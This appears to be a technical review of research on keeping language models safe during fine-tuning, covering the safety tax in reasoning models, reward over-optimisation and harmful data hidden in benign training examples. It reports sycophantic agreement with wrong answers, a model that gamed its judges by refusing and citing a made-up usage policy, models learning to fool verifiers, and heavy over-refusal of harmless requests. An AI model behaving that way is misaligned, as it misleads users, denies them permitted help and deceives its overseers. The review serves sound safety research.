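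In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation; the proposed answer was never wrong. The model got better at mathematics but also more likely to confirm users' wrong answers, including those about capital cities and medicine. The alignment examples showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection did best, and the KL and representation penalties also looked promising. The 95% confidence intervals were wide even with six seeds, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

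The medical experiment probably overstates the trade-off for ordinary fine-tuning, because the task was itself a kind of misbehaviour. A method that protects general alignment is more likely to interfere with learning to give bad medical advice than with learning to write appointment reminders. None of the seven methods used a verifier's scores and a policy gradient, so the curves provide little evidence of where AWARE would lie.

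The poor result for mixing may be partly due to the alignment data. A commenter on the post pointed out that a KL penalty should resemble training on extra examples if the original model had written the answers. Azarbal and colleagues replied that the original model had not written them, and that some of the preferred answers were good only in comparison with the rejected ones. They agreed that it would be valuable to repeat the experiment with the original model's own answers.

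The topic of the alignment examples also mattered. In the mathematics experiment, only alignment examples about common divisors prevented false agreement on common-divisor questions. In a toy experiment that isolated the effect, the researchers taught a model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions only, and accuracy on all other categories fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category mostly taught the model just that word. With five words from a category, accuracy began to recover in other categories too, but most slowly for words about negative emotions, the category closest to the changed one. A safety test that uses the same kinds of prompt as the alignment examples will therefore underestimate how much protection the model has lost on other kinds.

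Choosing the examples carefully can improve the trade-off. Kaczér and colleagues looked for harmless question-answer pairs to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models do. The highest-ranked pairs were often refusals, and removing the refusals kept the model's answers more coherent. Mixing in the remaining pairs gave better overall results than the other methods they compared, including the KL penalty. A newer method, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instead temporarily strengthens the unwanted trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. According to its abstract, this gives a better trade-off than regularisation.

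### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Researchers disagree about whether some loss of task performance is inevitable. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives mathematical limits on this loss. Goel and colleagues argue instead that the trade-off is "not fundamental" and comes from training objectives that do not adapt to risk.

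Chen and colleagues first analyse training on task data plus a set of safety examples:

minimise L_task(θ) + λ L_safe(θ),

where L_safe is the ordinary SFT loss on the safety examples. They define the capability gap as the task loss above the lowest possible value, and prove that at the exact minimum

capability gap ≤ λ Σ D(x) KL(μ_safe(x) ‖ μ_task(x)).

D(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the safety data, and μ_safe and μ_task are the distributions of answers in the two datasets. The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets, so the bound is zero when they share none. It is large when shared prompts have different answers in the two datasets.

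They also give an upper bound on the safety gap, which is how far the loss on the original safety data exceeds its lowest possible value. One part of this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. The rest depends on how much the available safety examples differ from the original ones, and no value of λ can remove it.

The capability bound rises with λ, but this does not prove that the actual loss rises too. Suppose both datasets contain only one prompt, the same in each, with two possible answers. The answers have probabilities of 90% and 10% in the task data, and 10% and 90% in the safety data. The exact minimum is at a weighted average of the two distributions, so the true gap is easy to compare with the bound.

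| λ | True capability gap | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 1.69 | 176 |

As λ increases, the bound grows without limit, but the true gap never exceeds 1.76. In other cases, the true gap can stay at zero over a range of penalty weights, as it did in the earlier two-answer calculation, which used a different loss, the policy-gradient term.

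If training finds the exact minimum, adding a regulariser cannot lower the task loss on the training data, because plain SFT already minimises it. Nor can the task loss fall as λ rises. If it did, the model trained with the larger λ would do better on both losses than the model trained with the smaller λ, so the latter would not be a minimum. These results don't establish the size of the cost, which may be zero. They also apply only to the training data, whereas developers care about performance on new questions, which a regulariser can improve by preventing overfitting.

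The bound also rests on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that log probabilities are bounded and that the model can reproduce each of the answer distributions. Their proof also needs one set of weights that reproduces the task answers on every task prompt and the safety answers on every other prompt. This assumption rules out interference between prompts through shared weights, which is how training on harmless appointment reminders could weaken refusals of the password request. A bound of zero for non-overlapping prompts therefore offers little reassurance about real models.

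The second analysis covers fine-tuning that keeps the weights within a distance ε of the safety-trained model's weights. If the safety loss cannot change faster than a rate L within that distance, it can rise by at most Lε. Under the theorem for task performance, the capability gap shrinks by at least the squared length of the task gradient divided by twice a smoothness constant, which limits how quickly that gradient can change. But the proof takes a full gradient step, which may be longer than ε allows. If ε were zero, the model could not change, yet the theorem would still guarantee an improvement. The theorem therefore needs a minimum value of ε, and it doesn't show how the cost to task performance grows as ε shrinks.

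Chen and colleagues measured safety and task performance by loss rather than by the model's behaviour. They trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset, and used the loss on Orca to measure safety. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. A higher λ lowered the loss on Orca and raised the task loss. The task loss rose least for a dataset of code changes, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, and more for Alpaca, whose prompts are similar. This agrees with the theory, although code also differs from general text in other ways. The experiments included no harmful requests, so they show a trade-off between two sets of instructions but not how large it is for refusals.

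Goel and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, under simplified assumptions. If examples differ in risk, a weight that follows the risk does better than any fixed weight, and the error grows at most in proportion to the average difference between the critic's score and the true risk. This is compatible with the limits on a fixed λ, because an adaptive method can improve the trade-off without removing it. Their results are consistent with this, since A-Reg's win rate on Alpaca mixed with harmful examples was usually a little below that of plain SFT. They did not trace full curves for fixed and adaptive penalties, which are needed to support a claim about the trade-off itself.

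Adaptation helps less when harmless data erodes safety, as A-Reg's results on school mathematics showed. To prevent this erosion, a method that penalises change on the training prompts has to restrain learning on harmless examples, which the developer wants the model to learn from. A penalty on separate safety prompts avoids this direct conflict, but its effect on the task still depends on how much the two kinds of prompt interfere through the shared weights, which has to be measured.

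## The cost to reasoning accuracy, and whether reinforcement learning lowers it

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before their final answer, are a harder test of safety training than the chat models in AWARE's experiments. Many of their tasks have exact answers, so errors can be counted directly, whereas a judge's average rating can hide a small loss in performance.

A small drop in per-step accuracy also matters more in longer answers. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never notices its mistakes. It will get a five-step answer right 99.5% of the time and a 100-step answer right about 90% of the time. If safety training lowers its per-step accuracy to 99.8%, those rates fall to 99.0% and about 82%. Real models catch some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect unless the training also makes them check less.

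### What a separate safety stage costs

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of adding safety training to a finished reasoning model. They started from s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen-32B-Instruct that had learned to reason from worked solutions, and gave it five epochs of SFT on 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

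| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |

AIME24 is a set of 30 competition problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points. DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91, leaving the model less accurate than before it was trained to reason. The SafeChain loss is less certain because nearly half of it comes from AIME24, where the model solved nine problems instead of twelve. SafeChain also removed only about half of the harmful answers, so the two fine-tuned models were not equally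 safe when their accuracy was compared.

Huang and colleagues named this loss of accuracy the safety tax. It comes from a later SFT stage, whereas a regulariser acts while the model learns its task, so neither figure estimates how much accuracy AWARE would lose. The experiment does show how much accuracy a reasoning model can lose through SFT on a thousand short refusals.

The loss of accuracy varied with the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1.01 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain, which is two questions out of 198. LIMO-32B lost 8.08 points, and its harmful score didn't improve (29.5% before, 30.5% after). Huang and colleagues suggested that SafeChain did less damage to the DeepSeek model because a related model had written the data. But the DeepSeek model's harmful score fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the training may simply have changed it less.

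### Safety data in another model's words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea by rewording the safety data. In their method, DGR, the model to be trained first restates each piece of reasoning and each answer in its own words. DGR keeps the original text if a restatement exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instruction instead of following it. The model is then trained on the resulting data with ordinary SFT.

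They applied it to s1.1-7B. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks (GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and gave safe answers an average of 38.3% of the time across three sets of harmful prompts.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, DGR | Safety, original wording | Safety, DGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
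| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewording recovered about three-quarters of the loss with DirectRefusal but only a fifth with STAR-1. DirectRefusal repeats the same short reasoning and R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step structure, while STAR-1's reasoning draws on written safety policies. Rewording breaks up a repeated template as well as bringing the text closer to the model's own, so some of the gain may come from longer and more varied reasoning rather than from the closer match. Rewording with a different model would separate the two effects.

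Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy on MATH500 fell as the trained model's answers became less similar to the original model's. This is weak evidence about what caused the drop, because a model that stops reasoning for any reason will write different text. In another experiment, with 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were reworded to 66.4% when all were. A separate experiment includes what appears to be the same run without rewording, but its accuracy there is 16.4%, so chance or some unreported difference can apparently shift these results by more than ten points.

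The result most relevant to AWARE used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in four bits each. With reworded DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B reached 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting point. AWARE also trains with LoRA, so the large losses under full-parameter training may overstate its risk. The run with the original wording isn't a useful comparison, because its scores on all three safety collections are identical to the untrained model's, which suggests that the training had no effect.

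A model can score well on reasoning and still refuse many harmless prompts. The original s1.1-7B answered every harmless prompt in XSTest, a set of requests that only look dangerous. After safety training on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it answered about half. Training on ten STAR-1 examples raised its safety score to 98.2%, but it then answered only 30.2% of the harmless prompts.

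### Forgetting under SFT and under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers sampled from the current model, while SFT usually trains on fixed answers from elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that this is why reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than SFT does.

Their argument starts from the fact that a task usually has many good solutions. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by algebra 30% of the time, by trial and error 10% of the time, and fails in the remaining 60%. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already succeeds, so algebra remains the more common method. SFT on a dataset that uses only trial and error has to make trial and error more common instead. If training reaches 98% accuracy and keeps the original 3:1 ratio, the forward KL from the original model is 1.68. If it reaches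 the same accuracy with 97% trial and error and 1% algebra, the KL is 2.83, which means the model has moved much further from the original.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs had a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models' old skills on six benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test. With GRPO, these scores hardly changed as performance on the new task improved. With SFT they fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

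The KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting under both SFT and reinforcement learning. It explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image task, it was possible to work out which correct labels would keep the model closest to the original. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from which answers the model learns, and a developer can get much of it by choosing better SFT data.

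*Retaining by Doing* (2025) treats SFT as minimising a forward KL to the ideal policy, and reinforcement learning as minimising a reverse KL. In a simulation with bell curves, SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when the starting distribution had a single peak, but more when it had several. Language models probably resemble the case with several peaks, since they can answer in many different ways.

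Neither result concerns refusals. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) make the most direct comparison for refusals. They trained two reasoning models for safety by SFT on several datasets, and by REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method, on the prompts from STAR-1. A general reward model scored the sampled answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and the average of the four reported reasoning scores (GPQA, MATH500, and AIME for 2024 and 2025).

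| Training | AIR-Bench, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIR-Bench, Qwen3-8B | Reasoning, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 54.5% | 40% | 67.7% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41% | 50.6% | 43% | 59.9% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25% | 52.7% | 29% | 64.7% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 54.5% | 51% | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 66% | 55.9% | 58% | 68.5% |

Reinforcement learning has the best averages in every column, but the fair comparison is with SFT on STAR-1, which uses the same prompts. SFT on STAR-1 did not lower reasoning accuracy on average, so there was no safety tax for reinforcement learning to remove. Reinforcement learning beat it on reasoning by 1.4 points for one model and 0.4 for the other. Its seven-point lead in safety for both models is more convincing, although Jia and colleagues tested mainly harmful requests, where indiscriminate refusal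 also improves the score. Their reinforcement learning also included a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy samples.

One proposed explanation for SFT's reasoning losses is a drop in entropy after words such as "wait" and "hmm", where a model often reconsiders its approach. On AIME24, this entropy was 3.12 for the original DeepSeek model, 2.73 after SFT and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. Yet the SFT model scored slightly higher on AIME24 than the original (46.88% against 46.30%), so the drop in entropy did not come with a loss of accuracy on this benchmark.

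Fine-tuning on the same STAR-1 data lowered s1.1-7B's accuracy by 17 points in the DGR experiments. One likely reason is the learning rate, which was ten times higher there (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 5 × 10⁻⁶). R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may have lost no accuracy because the model and the data both derive from DeepSeek-R1, but that would not explain why Qwen3-8B lost none either. The evaluations also limited answers to different lengths, 5,000 tokens in one study and about 32,000 in the other. A developer who sees a large safety tax should probably try a lower learning rate before changing the training method.

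*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of on-policy training. Its method, OPSA, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, with an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests or to help with harmless ones. The model being trained writes an answer without that instruction, and a KL loss pulls its prediction at each token towards the teacher's. The comparison method, *ThinkSafe* (2026), also has the model write its own safe answers under an instruction to refuse, but it generates them once and then applies SFT.

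Both methods therefore learn from the model's own text, but only OPSA keeps sampling as the model changes. OPSA gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning across five models, with the largest gains for the smallest ones (8.85 points for a 1.5B model and 5.49 for a 0.6B model). But the two methods also differ in other ways. OPSA compares whole next-token distributions, whereas SFT uses only one token at a time, and OPSA selects the teacher's instruction from 30 candidates by how often each turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. The teacher and the untrained model disagreed mostly in the first ten tokens of an answer, so OPSA concentrates its correction there, much as Constrained SFT mainly constrains the first few tokens. Unlike AWARE, OPSA doesn't need a score for the finished answer.

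### Reasoning training that shifts a safety direction

Safety and reasoning can also interfere when a developer teaches reasoning to a model that is already safe. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each processed 520 harmful prompts, once followed by a refusal and once by a harmful answer. The average difference between the two hidden states gives a safety direction for each layer. The same comparison between correct and incorrect solutions gives a reasoning direction. In the middle and later layers, the two directions pointed slightly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.13, so learning to reason better could push the model a little away from refusing.

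The remedy is a regulariser inside the task loss. Let h be a layer's hidden state during fine-tuning, h₀ the original model's hidden state on the same text, and S the safety direction with length 1. The movement along that direction is

d = (h − h₀) · S,

and training minimises

L_task + γ × (the average of d² over the chosen layers), with γ = 0.5.

If a hidden state moves by (3, 4) and the safety direction is (1, 0), then d is 3 and only that part of the movement adds to the penalty. Movement at right angles to S adds no penalty, so the model can still learn by moving in those directions.

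Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning, none of them harmful.

| Model and training | Harmful score | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 10.0% | 29.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 3B, SFT | 20.3% | 28.6% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 3B, SFT with penalty | 10.0% | 25.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 7B, before | 13.3% | 33.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
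| 7B, SFT | 25.3% | 35.7% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| 7B, SFT with penalty | 11.3% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% |

The penalty returned the harmful score to roughly its starting level. Zhu and colleagues say it also preserved reasoning, but they mostly compare with the model before fine-tuning. Compared with plain SFT, the baseline for the alignment cost, GPQA was 2.7 points lower for the 3B model and 4.4 lower for the 7B. This version of GPQA has 448 questions, so the standard error of an unpaired difference is about 3 points, and the true drop could be close to zero or quite large. The 7B model's AIME scores rose, but those tests have only 30 problems each. With the penalty, the 7B model also used extended reasoning less often, so it may have become safer partly by learning less of what the data was meant to teach.

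The explanation fits the 7B model better than the 3B. In the 7B model, plain SFT moved every chosen layer away from refusal. In the 3B model, it moved some layers towards refusal and others away, so the average shift was almost zero even though the harmful score doubled. Penalising the 7 layers first chosen in the 3B model stopped their movement but didn't restore safety, because later layers still shifted. Safety recovered only after Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty to 14 layers.

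SFT did not produce the combination of safety loss and preserved reasoning in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, or in the 3B Qwen model when it was trained on a different mathematics dataset. A developer should therefore check that a model has this problem before accepting lower reasoning accuracy to fix it. Where the problem did occur, a probe could still tell harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy after SFT, which agrees with the earlier evidence that fine-tuning mainly weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing.

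### Rewards that count helpfulness as well as safety

Reinforcement learning preserves task performance only if the reward encourages it. A model trained only on a safety reward can maximise it by refusing every request, so two recent methods add other rewards.

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two rewards. The safety reward uses string matching to check whether the final answer contains a standard refusal. It adds points for refusing a harmful prompt and subtracts them for refusing a harmless one, with extra points for writing a safety assessment first. The helpfulness reward applies only to harmless prompts. A reward model scores a group of answers, and the method standardises the scores within the group and sets any below the average to zero. If four reminders about a grandmother's bank appointment score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their rewards are 1.34, 0.45, 0 and 0.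 A mediocre but safe answer therefore gets no bonus, but it also avoids a penalty that could make a refusal score better.

The training took fewer than 200 steps and clearly improved safety. On WildGuardTest, which includes disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 31.6% to 6.4% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from 14.0% to 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 27.1% to 0.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.4 points for the smaller Qwen model and 2.9 for the larger, but fell by 8.3 for the Llama model. The paper describes this as a gain in mathematical reasoning, which is true of the Qwen models, but the Llama model's loss is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. The training rewarded answers that people would find helpful, which doesn't guarantee correct arithmetic.

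*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. Its four safety rewards cover whether the model assesses the request, avoids harmful content throughout its response, keeps its reasoning and answer consistent, and includes useful advice when it refuses. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns them using written guidelines for each prompt. Only the mathematics and coding rewards use exact checks.

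SAVeR² starts with SFT on 100 safety examples, then applies GRPO to safety and reasoning prompts together. When the two gradients conflict, it reverses SafeGrad's projection, removing the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient. Giving reasoning priority makes sense here, as in OGPSA, because the developer trusts the reasoning problems. The method also favours reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the projection removes less of the safety signal.

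The table gives average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge for three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. PPO is an older policy-gradient method. The GRPO and PPO rows show results for models trained with a single reward for a safe response.

| Safety training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.94% | 65.50% | 73.35% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 43.45% | 61.46% | 68.70% |
| GRPO | 44.21% | 61.75% | 72.49% |
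| PPO | 44.09% | 62.10% | 72.21% |
| AlphaAlign | 43.98% | 59.95% | 64.36% |
| SAVeR² | 47.39% | 64.82% | 73.84% |

Reinforcement learning still lowered reasoning accuracy. GRPO with a safety reward lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 3.75 points, almost as much as SFT on STAR-1 (4.04). The 14B model lost 0.86 points with GRPO, compared with 4.65 with SFT. SAVeR² kept average accuracy close to the original for all three models, though the 7B model still lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Leaving out the projection lowered the 7B model's MATH500 score from 93.06% to 90.60%, and leaving out the reasoning data had the same effect. Both changes are small for a test of 500 questions.

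These figures also make SAVeR² look better than it is. The 7B model's reasoning scores in the table appear to come from a version trained without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because the safety scores in the main comparison match that version's. It refused 47.67% of the harmless requests in three over-refusal tests, compared with 4.67% for the original model. Adding the look-alike prompts reduced over-refusal to 22.33% but also lowered average safety from 98.99% to 96.05%.

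### What carries over to a mixed loss

In AWARE, only the policy-gradient term is on-policy. The task term fits answers that another model or a person may have written, so it can still cause the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found under SFT. On clean data, the gate stays nearly closed for well-behaved answers, so most of the update is plain SFT. The advantage of pure reinforcement learning may then apply only to the small part of the update that comes from the alignment term.

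Relabelling is particularly risky for reasoning models because the short refusals that AWARE substitutes contain no reasoning and so closely resemble DirectRefusal. It would be safer to have the model itself reason about the request and refuse, as *ThinkSafe* does, and use the verifier to reject bad attempts. The developer could also have the model reword task answers before training, or keep the model's own correct solutions where code can check them. There is less room for this when training a house style, because the aim is to move away from the model's usual wording.

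Long reasoning also makes the policy-gradient term compute-intensive. The worked solutions that Zhu and colleagues used average about 2,400 tokens. At that length, the model would generate roughly 144 million tokens for AWARE's 60,000 sampled answers, and the verifier would have to process them all.

None of these experiments measures reasoning accuracy after combining SFT on outside task answers with on-policy safety updates, and the wider literature seems to lack such a test. It would need one reasoning model, one set of task data and four training runs: plain SFT, SFT with AWARE's policy-gradient term, SFT with safe answers that the model wrote beforehand, and reinforcement learning for both task and safety. If SFT with the policy-gradient term kept no more reasoning accuracy than SFT with the prewritten answers at the same harmful score, developers could skip the repeated sampling and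 train on the prewritten answers.

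## How the method fails and how to notice

Training runs usually log the task loss and the verifier's scores, but both can improve while the model gets worse. To catch this, a developer has to log a few other metrics and run tests that the training objective doesn't include.

### The score rises while the answers get worse

Every verifier overrates some bad answers. A policy-gradient update makes high-scoring answers more likely even when the scores are wrong, so a model trained for a long time tends to produce the overrated ones. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where raising the measured reward lowers the true one. Training against a monitor can teach a model to score well on the monitor without having the property the monitor is supposed to measure.

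The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings to follow the effect closely would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They called it the gold model, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they trained a language model against one of the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. The gain in gold score closely followed

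R = d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far from the start, or about 7.4 times the KL. Between those two points the model is getting worse but is still better than when training began, so a comparison with the starting model alone would not reveal the problem.

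If a second judge's score falls while the verifier's score rises, this suggests that the model has learned to produce a kind of answer that the verifier consistently overrates. Random errors in the scores cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose the verifier's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in the score is then a real gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A widening gap between the two scores is therefore normal if both are still rising.

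A KL penalty gives only partial protection. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's weight. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, it raised the score from the smaller reward model but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

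The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows that a strong enough penalty can keep a misleading answer rare if the reference model rarely writes it. Suppose the verifier scores an honest answer 0.9 and a misleading one 1.0, and the reference model writes the misleading one 0.1% of the time. The best policy writes it 0.27% of the time with β = 0.1, and 96% of the time with β = 0.01. If the reference model already writes the misleading answer 20% of the time, however, β = 0.1 still lets it rise to 40%, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference model, not on which answer is honest.

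Current language-model judges have the same weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its ratings. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed test set, but had very different effects when used to train chat models with GRPO.

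With judges that scored without reasoning first, the training score kept rising while the gold score began to fall. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, cite a made-up usage policy against it, and declare the refusal appropriate. These answers won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

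The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning, so it's not surprising that they shared its blind spots. The success against GPT-4.1 is more worrying, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. A second language model is therefore a useful but insufficient check, and people also need to read a sample of the answers. Liu and colleagues had already given the judges a rule against manipulative answers, and a KL penalty did not help in their runs.

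AWARE's safety verifier could be open to the same trick. A clear refusal with a safe alternative scores at least 0.25 higher if the verifier classifies the request as harmful rather than harmless, so a model that refuses a harmless request could raise its score by falsely claiming that the request broke a rule. Bhatt and colleagues report no such answers, but their runs may have been too short to produce them. They trained for three epochs on 5,000 examples, or about 470 updates with 32 examples each, whereas Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024.

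The gate also limits over-optimisation in AWARE. Bhatt and colleagues prove that it shrinks to zero as a prompt's mean score approaches 1, which leaves only the SFT term. But the proof is about the verifier's score, so the gate also closes when the model has learned to fool the verifier. A closing gate therefore isn't evidence that the answers are good, even though it is what a developer hopes to see.

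Answer length is easier to monitor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A steady change in length is therefore a reason to read the answers, but forcing length back to normal may only hide the problem.

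The most direct remedy is to save checkpoints regularly and return to the one with the highest independent score. A better verifier also helps. Gao and colleagues got higher gold scores with larger reward models and with more preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models of every size did little better than chance, so a verifier trained on a few hundred labels is likely to be unreliable.

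### Harm inside ordinary training examples

An accurate verifier can also miss harm because it never scores the text that contains it. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied training examples in which a harmful question and answer sit inside otherwise useful material, such as school mathematics. Two guard classifiers, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, blocked these examples far less often than the same harmful text alone.

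Their defence, Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT), works on single tokens. It compares two frozen models, the original safe model and a copy whose safety training the researchers have deliberately broken. Harmful tokens tend to be much more likely under the broken copy, while ordinary tokens are about equally likely under both. With the small regularisation constant that An and colleagues used, the method amounts to multiplying each token's SFT gradient by

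w = min(1, 2p_safe / (p_safe + p_broken)),

where the two p's are the models' probabilities for that token. A token with a probability of 30% under both models keeps its full weight. If the safe model gives a token 1% and the broken copy gives it 50%, w is 0.04 and the model learns almost nothing from it. An unusual but harmless word is rare under both models, so the method doesn't mistake it for harm.

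The table gives harmful scores and mathematics accuracy after training on GSM8K problems with hidden harmful content.

| Model | Plain SFT | Constrained SFT | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2% / 40.6% | 20.3% / 37.4% | 1.3% / 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2% / 76.1% | 51.8% / 74.8% | 33.3% / 74.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5% / 63.4% | 51.8% / 62.1% | 42.0% / 64.5% |

DR-SFT was the safest of the three for every model, with little loss of accuracy. But a third of Qwen's answers and two-fifths of Gemma's were still harmful, and the results were worse when the task was summarising dialogues, with harmful scores of 41% to 75%. An and colleagues say the method consistently preserves safety, but that is true only of the Llama model on mathematics. In these tests every training example contained hidden harm. When only 1% of the examples did, Qwen's harmful score was 31.8% with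 plain SFT and 16.3% with DR-SFT.

The comparison with Constrained SFT is also less fair than it looks, because An and colleagues ran it on the Llama and Qwen models without the warm-up it needs. In a separate test on openly harmful data, adding a warm-up cut Constrained SFT's harmful score from 25.2% to 6.1%, while DR-SFT stayed at 2.1%. The paper says that warm-up made the other methods more harmful, which contradicts its own figures.

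DR-SFT also depends on the broken copy. An and colleagues trained theirs on 2,500 unsafe examples in about a minute on four GPUs, and 500 examples worked nearly as well. If those examples leave out a kind of harm, the two models may assign similar probabilities to its tokens, and w will stay near 1. Since w is never negative, the method can only slow the learning of harmful text. Unlike AWARE, it cannot correct a model that was unsafe from the start.

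An ordinary safety test may miss the damage. In one version of the experiment, a Llama model trained with plain SFT gave harmful answers to 1.8% of harmful requests sent alone, but to 85.5% of those sent with an ordinary question from the task. DR-SFT lowered the second figure to 26.3%. A developer should also test harmful requests in the setting where the model will be used.

An and colleagues did not test AWARE, but its design suggests a weakness here. The gate uses only the model's own samples, so if the model solves the mathematics and declines the rest in those samples, SFT trains it on the whole training answer, including the harmful part. If the samples all score badly, relabelling replaces the useful part along with the harmful one. Splitting each training answer into passages and scoring them separately might help with both problems, but this needs testing.

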